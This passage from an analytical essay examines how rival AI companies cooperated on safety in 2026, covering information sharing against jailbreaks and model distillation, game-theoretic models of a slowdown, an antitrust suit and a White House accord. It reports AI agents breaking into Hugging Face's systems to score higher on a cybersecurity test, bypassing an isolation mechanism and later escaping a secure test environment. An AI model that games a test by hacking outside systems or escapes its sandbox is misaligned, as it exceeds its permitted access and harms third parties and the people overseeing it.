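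Each of the three companies had a large financial reason to cooperate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, US authorities estimate that unauthorized copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in revenue a year. Sharing information should help each company, because a copier blocked by one can turn to another, which will recognise it sooner if the first has passed on what it saw. Sharing also doesn't require any of them to give up a product or a customer it wants to keep.

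It is unclear how much revenue the sharing has saved, and it did not end the copying. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July 2026, three months after Bloomberg's report. The operators manipulated exchanges with OpenAI's models to extract their protected reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of widespread copying. In November, OpenAI shared its lessons with the rest of the industry in *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

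Copying is also a safety problem, according to Meserole, because the student acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the student openly, criminals can use it with no company monitoring them. The companies may sincerely believe this, but it also lets them use a safety agreement to protect their revenue. A model without safeguards is just as dangerous if its developer built it independently, but American companies would then have no breach of their terms to act on and less money at stake.

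### Attacks on software

Meserole also pointed to Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which help trusted security specialists find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them. He presented these as programmes of individual companies, so they are weaker evidence of cooperation between rivals. They may not need much cooperation, because finding a flaw in widely used software is close to what Barrett called a best-effort good. Once one company's model finds the flaw and someone writes a repair, everyone who installs the repair is safer.

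The specialists gain a head start on attackers. The developers presumably gain too, because a model that is good at hacking will alarm governments and customers less if defenders can use it first. Each developer therefore has a reason to run such a programme whatever its rivals do.

### Applying the five conditions

The table applies the five conditions that Askell and her co-authors proposed to the three cases in which rivals worked together.

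| Condition | Warnings through the Forum | Joint tests in 2025 | Action against copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | A signed agreement limits how recipients may use the information | Either company could withdraw access at any time | The companies already had the Forum's channel and legal terms |
| Shared upside | Members learn of flaws their own models may have | Each company sees its models through a rival's tests | Each can block copiers sooner |
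| Low exposure | A member reveals its flaws, but only to five other companies | The models were already public, so failures cost some embarrassment | A warning that nobody returns costs little |
| Low advantage | A member that takes warnings and gives none saves only some effort | A company that refused to return the favour would have gained little | A silent company leaves a copier free to compete with it |
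| Shared downside | Criminals can use the same jailbreak on several models | This is weak, since each company could still test the other's public models | All the companies lose revenue to the same copiers |

Action against copying meets the conditions best. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies can each send the other one warning, which takes staff time worth 1 and saves the recipient 10. If both send a warning, each gains 9. But a company that keeps quiet while the other sends one gains 10, so this is technically a prisoner's dilemma. Repeated dealings should overcome this small temptation, because a company that saves 1 by staying silent risks losing 9 in each later round if the other stops sending warnings.

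Now suppose the warning is about a copier that competes with both companies, so the sender also gains 2 when the recipient stops it. In the notation of the five conditions, *a* is 11, *b* is 1, *c* is 10 and *d* is 0. The inequality then holds for every value of *p*, so each company should send the warning even if it is certain to get nothing in return.

Warnings about jailbreaks are closer to the first version of the example. A company that sends one gains less from it directly, and may even prefer that a rival's model get the bad publicity. The Forum's explanation of why sharing is fragile is consistent with this: the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if companies fear that it will lead to penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

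These cases support the prediction that companies will cooperate when doing so requires little sacrifice and is useful to each of them. For copying, the official estimate of lost revenue is evidence of the stakes that doesn't depend on the fact that the companies cooperated. For the joint tests, the evidence is that both companies limited the exercise to released models. The cases cannot show that these conditions are sufficient, because companies announce the cooperation they achieve but there is no public list of the warnings they decided not to send.

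### Whether easy cooperation leads to harder cooperation

None of these arrangements, as the companies have described them, commits a developer to hold back a model. A Forum member could learn that its new model has a dangerous ability, warn the other five and release it the same day without breaking any published term. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists more demanding forms of cooperation, including an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. He argues that companies can make binding commitments and exchange expertise more easily by dealing with each other directly than through a body like the Forum, though fear of antitrust law may deter them.

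Critics can therefore argue that the Forum lets companies respond to public concern without changing what they do. Felstead notes that very few details of its information sharing are public. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* similarly complained that outsiders cannot read the full agreement or tell whether or how members will enforce it. The agreement's scope has not visibly grown either, since the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* still listed the original three categories in mid-2026, more than a year after the members signed.

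The criticism is strong about releases, but it goes too far if it means that the Forum achieves nothing. When a company fixes a jailbreak because a rival reported it, the company has changed its conduct, even if it releases its next model on schedule. The same contributor thought companies could also use the Forum to share safety research that they would not want to publish. Managers and lawyers who would reject a public paper for fear of bad publicity might approve a private exchange.

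The main reply to the critics is that companies have to start with easy matters to build the trust they need for harder ones, such as delaying a dangerous model. This could work if delay is an assurance game, in which each company prefers to delay as long as the others do, because a few years of reliable exchanges could convince each company that the others will. Trust alone will not be enough if delay is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by releasing its model whatever the others do.

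Easy cooperation could still help in a prisoner's dilemma if members offered it only to those who also cooperated in the harder way. In the earlier example of five firms, a defector gained 6, so the threat of losing warnings worth more than 6 would deter it. But the other firms would have to be willing to expel the defector, even though they would lose its warnings too. Nothing the Forum has published about the agreement includes such a threat.

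Some harder cooperation may have begun. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies are also planning a standards body. The same three had joined forces against copying in the spring, which is consistent with trust carrying over from one matter to the next.

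Recent accidents are at least as plausible an explanation. By the time Lehane spoke, every major AI company had reported cyber incidents involving its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). After those incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some releases or gave selected partners access first, and OpenAI paused some of its work. Unlike most of what the companies had done together, these measures required them to give something up, but neither company stopped developing new models.

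## The 2026 calls to slow AI development and the antitrust suit

None of the arrangements that rival AI companies had announced by mid-2026 required them to slow down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not offer to slow down themselves. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes their reference to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

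Some of this concern came from an accident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who signed the statement, compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

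### Nine hours in September

Amodei had not always thought that slowing down was possible. In January 2026, he argued that if democracies slowed down, autocracies would carry on, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, known as recursive self-improvement, which had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second was the OpenAI breach. It did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

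He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause when others proposed one in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous ones. The models of 2026 showed many of the faults that researchers needed to study. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

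*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the reactions to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction but said the details needed working through.

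The four men had reasons to say this whether or not they meant to slow down. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI, the US midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

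### What Anthropic promised alone

By "pacing", Amodei meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that they had done so. He did not propose to stop training models. His plan had three steps, which he called embedded evaluators, democratic coordination and global coordination.

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trained its models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic unilaterally committed to having embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI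 would follow.

Under democratic coordination, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support. For global coordination, he wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone could verify compliance.

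Anthropic had therefore promised to let people observe its work, but had not promised to slow down. The limits on speed were part of the steps that depended on rivals and governments.

The promise to admit evaluators still has some value, because companies cannot rely on each other's restraint unless they can observe it. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Peach Bottom's history supports him, since INPO's warnings alone did not change how the plant was run. An evaluator invited by Anthropic has even less power than INPO, which could at least affect a member's insurance premiums.

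China also limited how much time the plan could gain. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by the length of US companies' lead over their authoritarian rivals, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. If the lead were eight months, for example, American companies could slow down by eight months at most. This is hard to reconcile with his hope for an extra year or two unless the lead is that long, China also slows down, or the United States holds China back. Amodei has also pursued the last of these. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

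### Sacks's dare and earlier promises

Late on the day the essay appeared, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that if they did not, the public would know that the calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

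Sacks was right that a company needs nobody's permission to slow its own work, but Anthropic had already explained why it thought a pause by one laboratory would achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company, via a technology newsletter, as saying that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not lead to the wider deliberation that was missing.

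Companies have worded such promises to try to avoid being the only one to stop. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. (OpenAI defines this as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival's values and progress met these conditions.

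In 2023, Anthropic made a more demanding promise than the September pledge. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, a rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors were doing. Puel describes the September pledge as modest but the first unilateral one by any laboratory, although the 2023 promise was also unilateral. Anthropic dropped that promise in early 2026. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

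A company can also weaken a conditional promise by leaving its terms vague. Lawfare, a site on law and security, quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." OpenAI's charter described the trigger only roughly and let OpenAI judge whether it had been met.

### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is correct, they need an outside penalty to cooperate, whereas in an assurance game they would need only better information about each other.

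An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If they move at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 80%. Each company would lose 400 in a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is negligible if both go slowly. If one races, it creates most of the risk, and a second racer would add only a little, because one company losing control of a model is enough to cause a catastrophe.

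The table shows what one company can expect under two beliefs about the risk. The letters are the same ones used earlier for the five conditions, and cooperation here means going slowly.

| Outcome | Risk is 10% with one racer, 12% with two | Risk is 5% with one racer, 6% with two |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly (*a*) | 50 | 50 |
| This company goes slowly, its rival races (*b*) | −20 | 0 |
| This company races, its rival goes slowly (*c*) | 40 | 60 |
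| Both race (*d*) | 2 | 26 |

At the higher risk, this is an assurance game. If a company expects its rival to go slowly, it gets 50 by doing the same and 40 by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it gets 2 by racing and −20 by holding back. It does better by going slowly if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above about 69%. At the lower risk, the company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes from one type to the other when a lone racer creates a risk of 7.5%, because racing alone raises the company's expected prize by 30, and 7.5% of 400 is also 30.

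Two companies in the same race can therefore face different incentives. Suppose one believes the higher risk estimate and the other believes the lower. The less worried company will race whatever the other does. The more worried company can foresee this and will race too, because it prefers a payoff of 2 to one of −20. A single doubter among the four companies whose leaders spoke on 12 September would produce the same result if it were close enough to the front.

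The case for a prisoner's dilemma rests mainly on the size of the prize. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei wrote, Anthropic was leading the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, and was preparing to go public while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. In Gan's model of three laboratories, the contest for the prize explained more of the excess danger than did the harm each laboratory ignored. Executives may also count a catastrophe as a loss of less than 400, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Other people bear any loss beyond that, which makes racing more attractive.

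However, the people who run the companies would suffer the catastrophe too. If Amodei believes what he wrote about the internet, he has a strong personal reason to prefer a slow race to a fast one. He also argued that developers could keep their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown, since all of them would slow together. In the table, both companies still have an even chance of the prize when both go slowly.

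Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a related argument about the United States and China in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it risks war, loss of control over the technology and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Each government should then prefer joint restraint to a race, as long as it can trust the other. They call this a trust dilemma, or assurance game. The argument requires both governments to take these dangers seriously, because a government that believes in the military advantage but not in the loss of control may still think the race is worthwhile.

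Companies can also change the payoffs through recruiting. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described how Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Amodei wrote that other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few candidates. If so, a careful company recovers some of what it loses by being careful alone, which raises *b*. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which also pushes the others to go faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. In the example, a worried company would slow down alone only if better recruiting were worth more than 22 at the higher risk, or more than 26 at the lower.

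### What would tell the two games apart

The September endorsements are poor evidence for either game. In both columns of the table, a company that races does much better if its rival goes slowly (40 against 2, or 60 against 26), so even a company that plans to race has a reason to praise restraint. Barrett and Dannenberg's students behaved similarly when they did not know the threshold, pledging more and contributing less.

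Sacks's dare is no better as a test. He would treat a company's refusal to slow down alone as proof of bad faith, but a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would also refuse to go first, because −20 is worse than 2 and 0 is worse than 26.

More useful evidence would come from a company that can verify that its rivals have slowed down. If it speeds up, it was in a prisoner's dilemma. If it holds back when it could have taken the lead, and no law or shortage of computing power is stopping it, the assurance game is the better description. Nobody could observe this in September 2026, because the companies had not said what "slow" would mean in practice.

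A company's attitude to inspection is an earlier clue to whether it would slow down if its rivals did. A company that would do so wants rivals to see how it behaves, because joint restraint depends on their confidence, while one that plans to race while appearing restrained wants to keep inspectors out. Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators is therefore modest evidence of an assurance game. It would be stronger evidence if the evaluators measured how fast the company was improving its models and published the result, though sharing such figures among competitors can raise legal problems.

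### How antitrust law treats an agreement to slow down

Antitrust law protects competition, which an agreement among rivals to slow down would reduce. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". As Lawfare explains, courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the justification, and these have traditionally included agreements between competitors to limit output.

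A joint slowdown might fall into either category. A common testing standard that delays releases by a few weeks looks like the ordinary work of a standards body, which courts usually judge by the rule of reason. A promise not to release anything above a certain capability before a certain date looks more like a limit on output. Lawfare points out that the features that would make a pause believable, such as a clear trigger and end, also make it resemble a detailed agreement between competitors on when to release products. Keeping the promise vague makes companies safer in court but gives them less reason to trust each other.

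Good intentions may not protect a slowdown agreement from antitrust law either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI company that defends a slowdown by saying competition is unsafe would be making a very similar argument. It would do better to show that the agreement improves the product, for example because customers will not buy models they cannot trust.

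Antitrust risk can also turn the companies' assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. The risk applies only to joint restraint, so it lowers only *a*. In the higher-risk column of the table, a company gets 50 if both go slowly and 40 if it races against a slow rival. If each company expects lawsuits to reduce its payoff from an agreement by more than 10, racing becomes the better choice even against a rival that is certain to hold back.

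### Buist v. Anthropic

The first such lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Huamani reports that they pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and that this made the subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they are asking for a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

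Even a small loss per customer could become expensive. If a slowdown reduced the value of each subscription by $1 a month for 20 million people, a year of it would come to $240 million, or $720 million after trebling. (These figures are only an illustration.)

The plaintiffs relied on executives' public statements and press reports, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. They allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. They say OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed the agreement a few days later, when he stated that the three companies' joint safety work had already begun. They also cite the July staff statement as a sign that the coordination had started earlier.

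Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. According to Stan, the plaintiffs also use these remarks against the companies, treating Amodei's as proof that they knew they were coordinating and Altman's as proof that they meant to go ahead anyway.

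The complaint's obvious weakness is its evidence of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that point to an actual agreement, because rivals often behave alike without one. When Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", he may have been expressing an opinion without committing to anything. Hassabis said only that the direction was right. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing on the speed of development. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers received a worse product than they otherwise would have, which is difficult if nobody can tell how good the next model would have been.

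Sacks suspected that the executives would do nothing, whereas the plaintiffs say the executives made a binding deal. If the pledges were empty, the suit should fail. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

They also accept some ways of slowing down. Huamani reports that they do not object if each company decides separately to slow its own progress. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation either. They oppose private agreements to slow down. This objection covers a conditional commitment between rivals, because "we will slow down if you do" becomes an agreement as soon as the other side accepts.

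### Leave the law alone, explain it or make an exception

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether competing AI companies needed special protection to coordinate on safety. Some thought current law was enough. One argued that the United States has traditionally disfavoured exemptions and should not make one for AI. This specialist thought the big developers had already shown that their incentives did not lead them to prevent harm, and so should be regulated in advance. Another accepted that fear of the law might keep companies from some useful cooperation, but thought a standard-setting body could handle safety within existing rules.

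The most common answer was that the agencies should give guidance rather than Congress creating an exemption. The Department of Justice can issue a business review letter, and the Federal Trade Commission an advisory opinion, to tell companies beforehand whether the agency expects to challenge a particular plan. Two specialists doubted that Congress would write a good exemption, and one of them added that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. The same specialist warned agencies and courts not to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, because they might then have to consider many other social goals too. The engineers' case may forbid such weighing anyway.

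Guidance would reassure companies about the government but would not protect them from private lawsuits. A business review letter states only what the Department of Justice intends to do, so plaintiffs such as the four subscribers could still sue. Companies that fear treble damages from such suits more than action by the agencies may want a law.

The case for an antitrust exemption is that fear alone can prevent cooperation that a court would have allowed. Lawfare argues that perceived legal risk is enough to deter cautious companies, in an industry where competition already encourages them to cut corners on safety. Congress could create safe harbours for defined kinds of cooperation, or copy the antitrust exemption that already lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks. But that exemption covers an easier kind of cooperation, because companies can share warnings about attackers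 without taking anything away from customers. An agreement to delay better models would make customers wait for them. Only one of the specialists whose views the Chamber published was open to an exemption for explicit coordination, partly because they feared a slippery slope without one.

Critics suspect that an exemption would mainly serve the companies asking for it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. The suspicion has a sound economic basis, because if four companies improve their products more slowly and keep charging the same prices, they save money on research and computing while their customers get less. One specialist on the Chamber's panel noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

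The effect on smaller rivals depends on the terms. A deal that slows only the leaders gives others more time to catch up, so it is a poor way to protect a lead. It could protect that lead very well if the leaders also write costly standards that every newcomer must meet. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, during an argument with Sacks and others, by saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. An exemption that covered only safety, expired on a fixed date and required public minutes would be harder to abuse, though companies would still be tempted to try.

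Whether an exemption would help also depends on which game the companies are playing. If slowing down is an assurance game and legal risk is what prevents cooperation, an exemption would let the companies slow down together, given good inspection. If it is a prisoner's dilemma even without the legal risk, companies with an exemption will still race. In the lower-risk column of the table, a penalty of more than 10 on racing would make restraint the better choice against a rival that slows down, and a penalty of more than 26 would make it the better choice whatever the rival does. Only a government could impose such a penalty on companies that had not agreed to it.

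### What the companies did next

Some companies held back that autumn, but mostly by their own separate decisions. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. In late September, according to a Fortune headline, it paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some releases or gave selected partners access first, but they kept working on new models. A company can take all these measures to protect itself. Another escape would expose OpenAI to lawsuits and embarrassment whether or not Google slowed down, so the pauses are weak evidence of how the companies would behave under a joint agreement.

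Anthropic did not delay its own share offering, which Karpf took as a sign that Amodei's concern had limits. By November the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House accord of 29 September recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

In his November sequel, Amodei turned to legislation. He again rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He proposed that a US law on frontier AI should contain five elements:

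- developers would have to assess the risks of their models
- they would have to test the models and submit to audits
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies
- speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors by itself
- the law would pace the development of frontier AI more generally.

A law of this kind avoids the antitrust problem because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other. It also binds companies that would rather race, which no voluntary pact can do. Amodei wanted the law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also opposed weakening liability. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed the new law. These positions are hard to explain as a bid for regulatory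 capture, since an incumbent seeking protection would normally want one national rule and immunity from lawsuits.

Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei on both points but thought the standard Anthropic sets for the industry is still far too low. He was also unconvinced by Amodei's statement that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In his view, the company sometimes does the right thing when this hurts it in the near term and sometimes does not.

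Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards following the proposed framework, which the company hoped to formalise over time. Until it does, Anthropic can withdraw these actions, as it withdrew its 2023 promise to pause.

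## The White House accord and the planned industry standards body

A company may find it harder to withdraw a promise if its rivals have made the same one and somebody checks that they all keep it. In September 2026, AI companies pursued two such arrangements. Six companies signed a short accord at the White House, and three of those six were also planning their own standards body.

President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The executives were the chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, who signed for SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to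 use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Four layers of controls

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of controls and audits for each company:

- Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
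- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

Several layers of checks can catch more faults than a single layer, but only if they don't all miss the same ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's controls miss 20% of dangerous faults, the internal team misses half of those, and the outside auditor misses half of what remains. Then 5% of the faults get through. If the auditor only repeats the internal team's tests, it finds nothing new and 10% get through. Four layers also divide the responsibility among four groups, and at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the owner, the industry and the regulator all failed to act on signs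 of corrosion.

Signing required little change from the companies. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noted that they had already adopted several of these practices, though they did not always work. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

The signatories did not need to agree about the danger either. Two weeks before the signing, Huang had said that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". Anthropic, by contrast, warned investors in a leaked prospectus for its share offering that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Huang and Amodei could both sign the accord because neither promised to slow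 down.

### What the accord leaves out

The accord set no deadlines when the companies signed it, and it has no penalties. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and acknowledged in the text that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

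The accord gives nobody outside a company the power to stop it from releasing a model. A board committee could block a release if the board gave it the authority, but directors could already do that before the accord. The four layers don't specify how dangerous a model has to be before the committee must hold it back. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should also reach independent directors. That would help if the executives had kept the warnings to themselves, but not if the directors shared the executives' priorities.

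The outside audits are also poorly defined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not establish who may conduct them, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or limit the audit to areas where it expected to do well. Desai's company sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors, but the accord does leave these questions open. Responsible Care also introduced certification by outside auditors, and researchers found no measurable effect on accidents or emissions.

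The accord's handling of audit findings also limits how much trust it can build between rivals. An agreement without penalties has to work mainly by making each company more confident that its rivals will cooperate. A company can learn that a rival has hired an auditor, but the auditor reports to the rival's own board, and none of the four layers requires the rival to publish the report or show it to other signatories. Each company will therefore know that the others have been audited, but not whether they are safe.

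Opinions of the accord differed even among people who welcomed it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who two weeks earlier had dared the companies to slow down, said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

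### Dates without penalties

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

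On 3 December, the task force met the six companies and they agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates. The table shows them alongside what remains unresolved.

| Layer | Date | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum must be |
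| Internal team | Form it by 31 December | Whether it can delay a release |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December | Who qualifies, and when the audit must be finished |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance | What follows if it finds a breach |

The White House's statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls that monitor models "around critical areas". IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting, noted that a full definition of those areas was still missing.

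The dates are an improvement because signatories had no deadlines in October, and outsiders can now tell whether a company has met one. In January, anyone can ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name. But a company that hires an auditor on 31 December meets the deadline even if the auditor finishes years later, and the companies promised only to "aim" to hold the board meeting on time.

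The commitments are voluntary, but breaking them might have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that falsely advertised an independent audit could be breaking existing law. It would be harder for the commission to act against a signatory that openly dropped its auditor. The threat of new legislation could help enforce the commitments, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power helped INPO, but the administration has weakened that threat by repeatedly stating its dislike of regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that on the day of the signing the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

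### From Hassabis's proposal to a private body

The idea for the industry's standards body came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In July 2026, he proposed a US organisation to test the most capable models before companies released them. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need world-class specialists and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

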